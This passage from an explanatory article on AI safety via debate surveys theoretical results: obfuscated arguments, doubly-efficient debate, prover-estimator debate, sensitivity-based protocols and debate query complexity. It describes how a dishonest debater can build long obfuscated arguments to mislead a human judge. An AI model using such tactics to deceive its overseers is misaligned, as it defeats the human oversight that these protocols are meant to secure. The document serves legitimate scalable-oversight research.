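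Barnes and Christiano give a similar example but doubt that it would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. Other obfuscated arguments look more ordinary. To defend any false claim F, Alice can pick a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and argue for two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the "if" statement is false. If A is false, the "if" statement is true by the rules of logic, but "A" is false. Alice can split each subclaim again in a similar way, and exactly one of the resulting statements is always false. After 20 rounds there are about a million statements.

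The team discovered the problem when people debated physics questions, such as one about an iceberg, in front of human judges. The judges had passed a reasoning test but had each got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments often looked much the same, because they were also long and could be ruined by a single error. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on a single step, which the team thought was probably unreasonable.

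These experiments show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the arguments would win or whether AI systems would learn to use them. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, has since said that later oversight experiments lacked the statistical power to detect the problem.

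In 2020, Barnes and Christiano couldn't see how to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but they had no proof that it was impossible. They concluded that their earlier hopes for debate depended on debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a randomised verifier can check in polynomial time. The honest debater must then be able to write out an argument short enough for someone to check in full.

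### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) accepts this limit and makes debate work well within it. Alice writes out all her work in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks them all and points to one that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and consults a person at most once. If the work takes T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

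Obfuscation doesn't help Alice here, because Bob can check every step himself, assuming he can accurately predict what a person would say about each one.

People also disagree with one another, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and she leaves one out, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with 75%. Small errors could add up over a long review, since 1,000 probabilities that are each off by 0.001 might reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on how much errors can build up. If no probability is off by more than some amount, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most K times that amount.

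The number of human answers then grows with K² but not with the length of the review. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would still collect about 20 million answers to a single question, although a more careful analysis would probably show that far fewer are enough.

The theorem solves the problem only for work that the debaters can write out in full, though it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may answer a question quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, while a version of the work that people can follow might be as long as the training data. If the system takes a million steps and the readable version takes the square of that, Alice would have to write out a trillion steps.

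Alice could instead write a short outline and expand only the step that Bob challenges, but Bob may not know which step to challenge, which was the original problem. The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes himself and ask Alice which range contains the smaller one. If she can't say, he has little reason to trust her claims about the original ranges. According to the post, this test works in some cases and fails in others.

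### Asking Bob for probabilities

A protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced in *Prover-Estimator Debate* doesn't require Bob to find the error. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. With d rounds of splitting and a chosen number ρ, which must be at least 1, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is "yes". A computer draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) points if the draw matches her answer.
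2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the question into q subclaims whose answers settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The computer draws one combination and works out what it implies for the question. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
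5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.
6. After the last split, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability, depending on whether she predicted the direction correctly.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose her claim is false and she splits it once into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to be true. One subclaim is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other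 time, for an average of zero. She also averages zero if she says that 90% is too high. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim, and Alice would have won nine times out of ten.

But Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose Alice's argument consists of 100 subclaims that are all true and all necessary, with ρ = 4 and one round of splitting. If Bob is honest, Alice earns 1/16 (0.0625) of a point at the start. If he says that the claim is false and that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true, she earns nothing at the start and can win back only 0.01 at the end, so her score is hardly better than a dishonest debater's.

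Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore require stability for an honest Alice to succeed. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The split into 100 necessary subclaims is only 100-stable, because if one subclaim is picked at random and made false, each has a 1% chance of being the one changed, but the conclusion always changes. Setting ρ to 100 would restore the guarantee, but Alice's reward for a correct answer would fall to 1/10,000 of a point.

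If every split is ρ-stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, an honest Alice averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, whatever Bob does. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that keeps her average to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Stability is needed only for the lower bound, which lets true arguments win. The upper bound holds without it, so a fragile false argument still loses.

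Irving stresses that Alice also has to know the answers to her subclaims. Without this requirement, anyone could make a fragile argument stable by rewriting it as a polynomial over a finite field, much as in the proof that IP = PSPACE. The rewritten argument would contain plenty of evidence, but Alice might not be able to evaluate any of it.

This solution is also conditional, and its conditions are hard to meet. Bob's work grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims that is about 11 billion, so Alice can split a question into only a few parts at a time. Bob's work also grows with 1/η², and η has to be smaller than the rewards it might distort. The proof constructs Bob by a process that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. His strategy also depends on Alice's, so developers would have to retrain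 him whenever hers changes.

Even the definition of stability took more than one attempt. An early version of the paper defined it using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three later co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### The price of a fragile argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and she loses immediately if the sensitivity is above a limit ρ. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for them to debate next. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

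To calculate the sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of mistakes that could change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. Theorists call it fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

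For example, Alice and Bob might agree that a statistical assumption is justified if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice might claim that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If he checks one at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a paper that Alice is wrong about. If she had claimed only 50 of the 99, one mistake would be enough to change the conclusion, and the sensitivity would be 50.

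With a limit of 4 and three rounds of splitting, a debate has at least a 1/64 probability of exposing a false claim, so 293 debates are enough to expose it with 99% probability. The full tree would have 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. With a limit of 50, Bob would need about 576,000 debates for the same 99% probability.

Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or estimate their probabilities. The same strategy works for him against every Alice, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. This makes it a much stronger conditional solution than prover-estimator debate, though Alice still needs a stable argument.

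Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol of a certain kind can do much better. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, who can see Alice's whole tree of subclaims but can learn human judgments only by asking for them. They assume that no two subclaims at the bottom of the tree involve the same question and that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgments are, must ask for at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d of them. With three rounds (d = 3) and a sensitivity of 50, 99% reliability requires at least 122,500 judgments.

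A contract of 300 clauses that must all be acceptable is a tree with one split and a sensitivity of 300. For 99% reliability, the formula gives 294 judgments, the same number as when a verifier checks a single prover's claim about that contract. In a debate, the opponent, Bob, can point the judge to the bad clause. But if he has to check clauses one at a time to find it, the debate doesn't reduce the total, because the new theorem counts his predictions of human judgment along with the judge's questions.

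The theorem's bound applies to the combined work of Bob and the judge, so it doesn't mean that a person has to answer 122,500 questions. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks only one question, but Bob may have to check the whole tree first. Developers may not mind Bob's share of the work if computing is cheap.

This limit has been proved, but it depends on what Bob has access to. It doesn't apply if he can locate the mistakes without checking clauses one by one, for example because he has seen many contracts and knows which wording usually causes trouble. It also depends on the answers at the bottom varying independently. In the factoring example they don't, and Bob can use a quick test to learn that one of Alice's million ranges contains a factor without checking any of them.

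Li and colleagues describe their protocol as the best possible for each individual claim, but their theorem covers only checking one fixed tree, and a different argument might establish or refute the same claim. They treat human judgment as a black box, an assumption they say future protocols might relax. They doubt that anyone could read human judgment like code but think a weaker form of access might still help.

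### How many bits the judge has to read

A limit on Bob's work leaves open how little the judge can get away with. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study the judge's share alone and assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read from the input and the debate transcript together. The honest debater must be able to win whatever the opponent does. With logarithms to base 2 and an input of n bits, the paper proves these bounds:

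- DQC(f) is greater than log n if f depends on every bit of the input.
- DQC(f) is at most log s + 3 if a circuit with s gates computes f.
- DQC(f) is at most a fixed multiple of log n exactly when f is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

The lower bound comes from counting. A judge chooses each bit to read after seeing the previous ones. If the judge reads ℓ bits, there are fewer than 2^ℓ different positions it could ever read, and it can't detect a change to an input bit outside those positions. Randomness helps very little, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

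For the upper bound, Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. For an input of a million bits and a circuit of a billion gates, the judge reads at most 33 bits. The lower bound for an input of that size is 20 bits.

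Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but their theorems don't show this. A circuit of a trillion gates raises the upper bound to 43 bits, and the fixed multiple of log n can be larger for harder problems.

For problems in PSPACE that may have no small circuit, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge must read now depends on the size of the circuit for judging the debate, which can be far smaller than any circuit for solving the problem. For instance, if the question is whether any setting of the variables satisfies a huge logical formula, the debater who says "yes" writes down a setting. If 100 million gates are enough to check it, the judge has to read at most 30 bits.

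### What a higher minimum would prove

These results leave little room for a stronger impossibility theorem about how much the judge must read. For any problem in PSPACE/poly, the judge needs to read at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. A proof could therefore show only that the multiple is larger than 1 or that a few extra bits are necessary, though proving even the latter would be a breakthrough.

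Suppose someone proved that the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits for some problem in NP. Since log s + 3 bits are always enough, log s + 3 would have to be at least log n + 6, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the best proven lower bound for a specific problem in NP was about 5n. For an input of a million bits, showing that the judge must read 26 bits instead of 20 would therefore mean showing that the problem needs more than 8 million gates, while the best proven bound was about 5 million.

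The argument is correct, and it means that any barrier to proving that functions need large circuits, such as the natural proofs barrier, is also a barrier to proving that a judge must read many bits of a debate. If strong pseudorandom functions exist with circuits of n² gates, a judge never has to read more than 2 log n + 3 bits to settle a debate about one of them, so no natural proof can show that some other function requires more. The barrier applies to proofs of a smaller lower bound, log n + 6 bits, only if pseudorandom functions have circuits with fewer than 8n gates.

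This barrier comes from the method of analysis, so it gives no reason to think that judging a debate takes little work. Theorists haven't managed to prove that an NP problem needs more than about 5n gates, but few of them have concluded that such problems have small circuits. Similarly, the lack of a proof that a judge must read 26 bits isn't evidence about whether 25 would be enough.

The upper bounds prove that the judge needs to read very little, but DQC leaves out the debaters' work, which is most of the work in a debate. Alice may have to write down a billion gate values, and Bob may have to check them all. In the debate about the formula, the judge reads at most 30 bits, but a debater might need longer than the age of the universe to find a setting that satisfies the formula. DQC can therefore be low even for problems that no real debater can solve.

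A bit is also a poor measure of human effort. A person can read 30 bits in a few seconds, but might need a day to decide whether a study has a serious flaw. The definition treats the correct answer as a fixed function of the input and doesn't involve human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgment and debaters with limited computing power as open problems, so their claim of strong support for debate as a practical method is premature. An obfuscated argument takes the judge almost no effort to read. Bob would need only 20 bits to name the false range among Alice's million, but he doesn't know which one it is.
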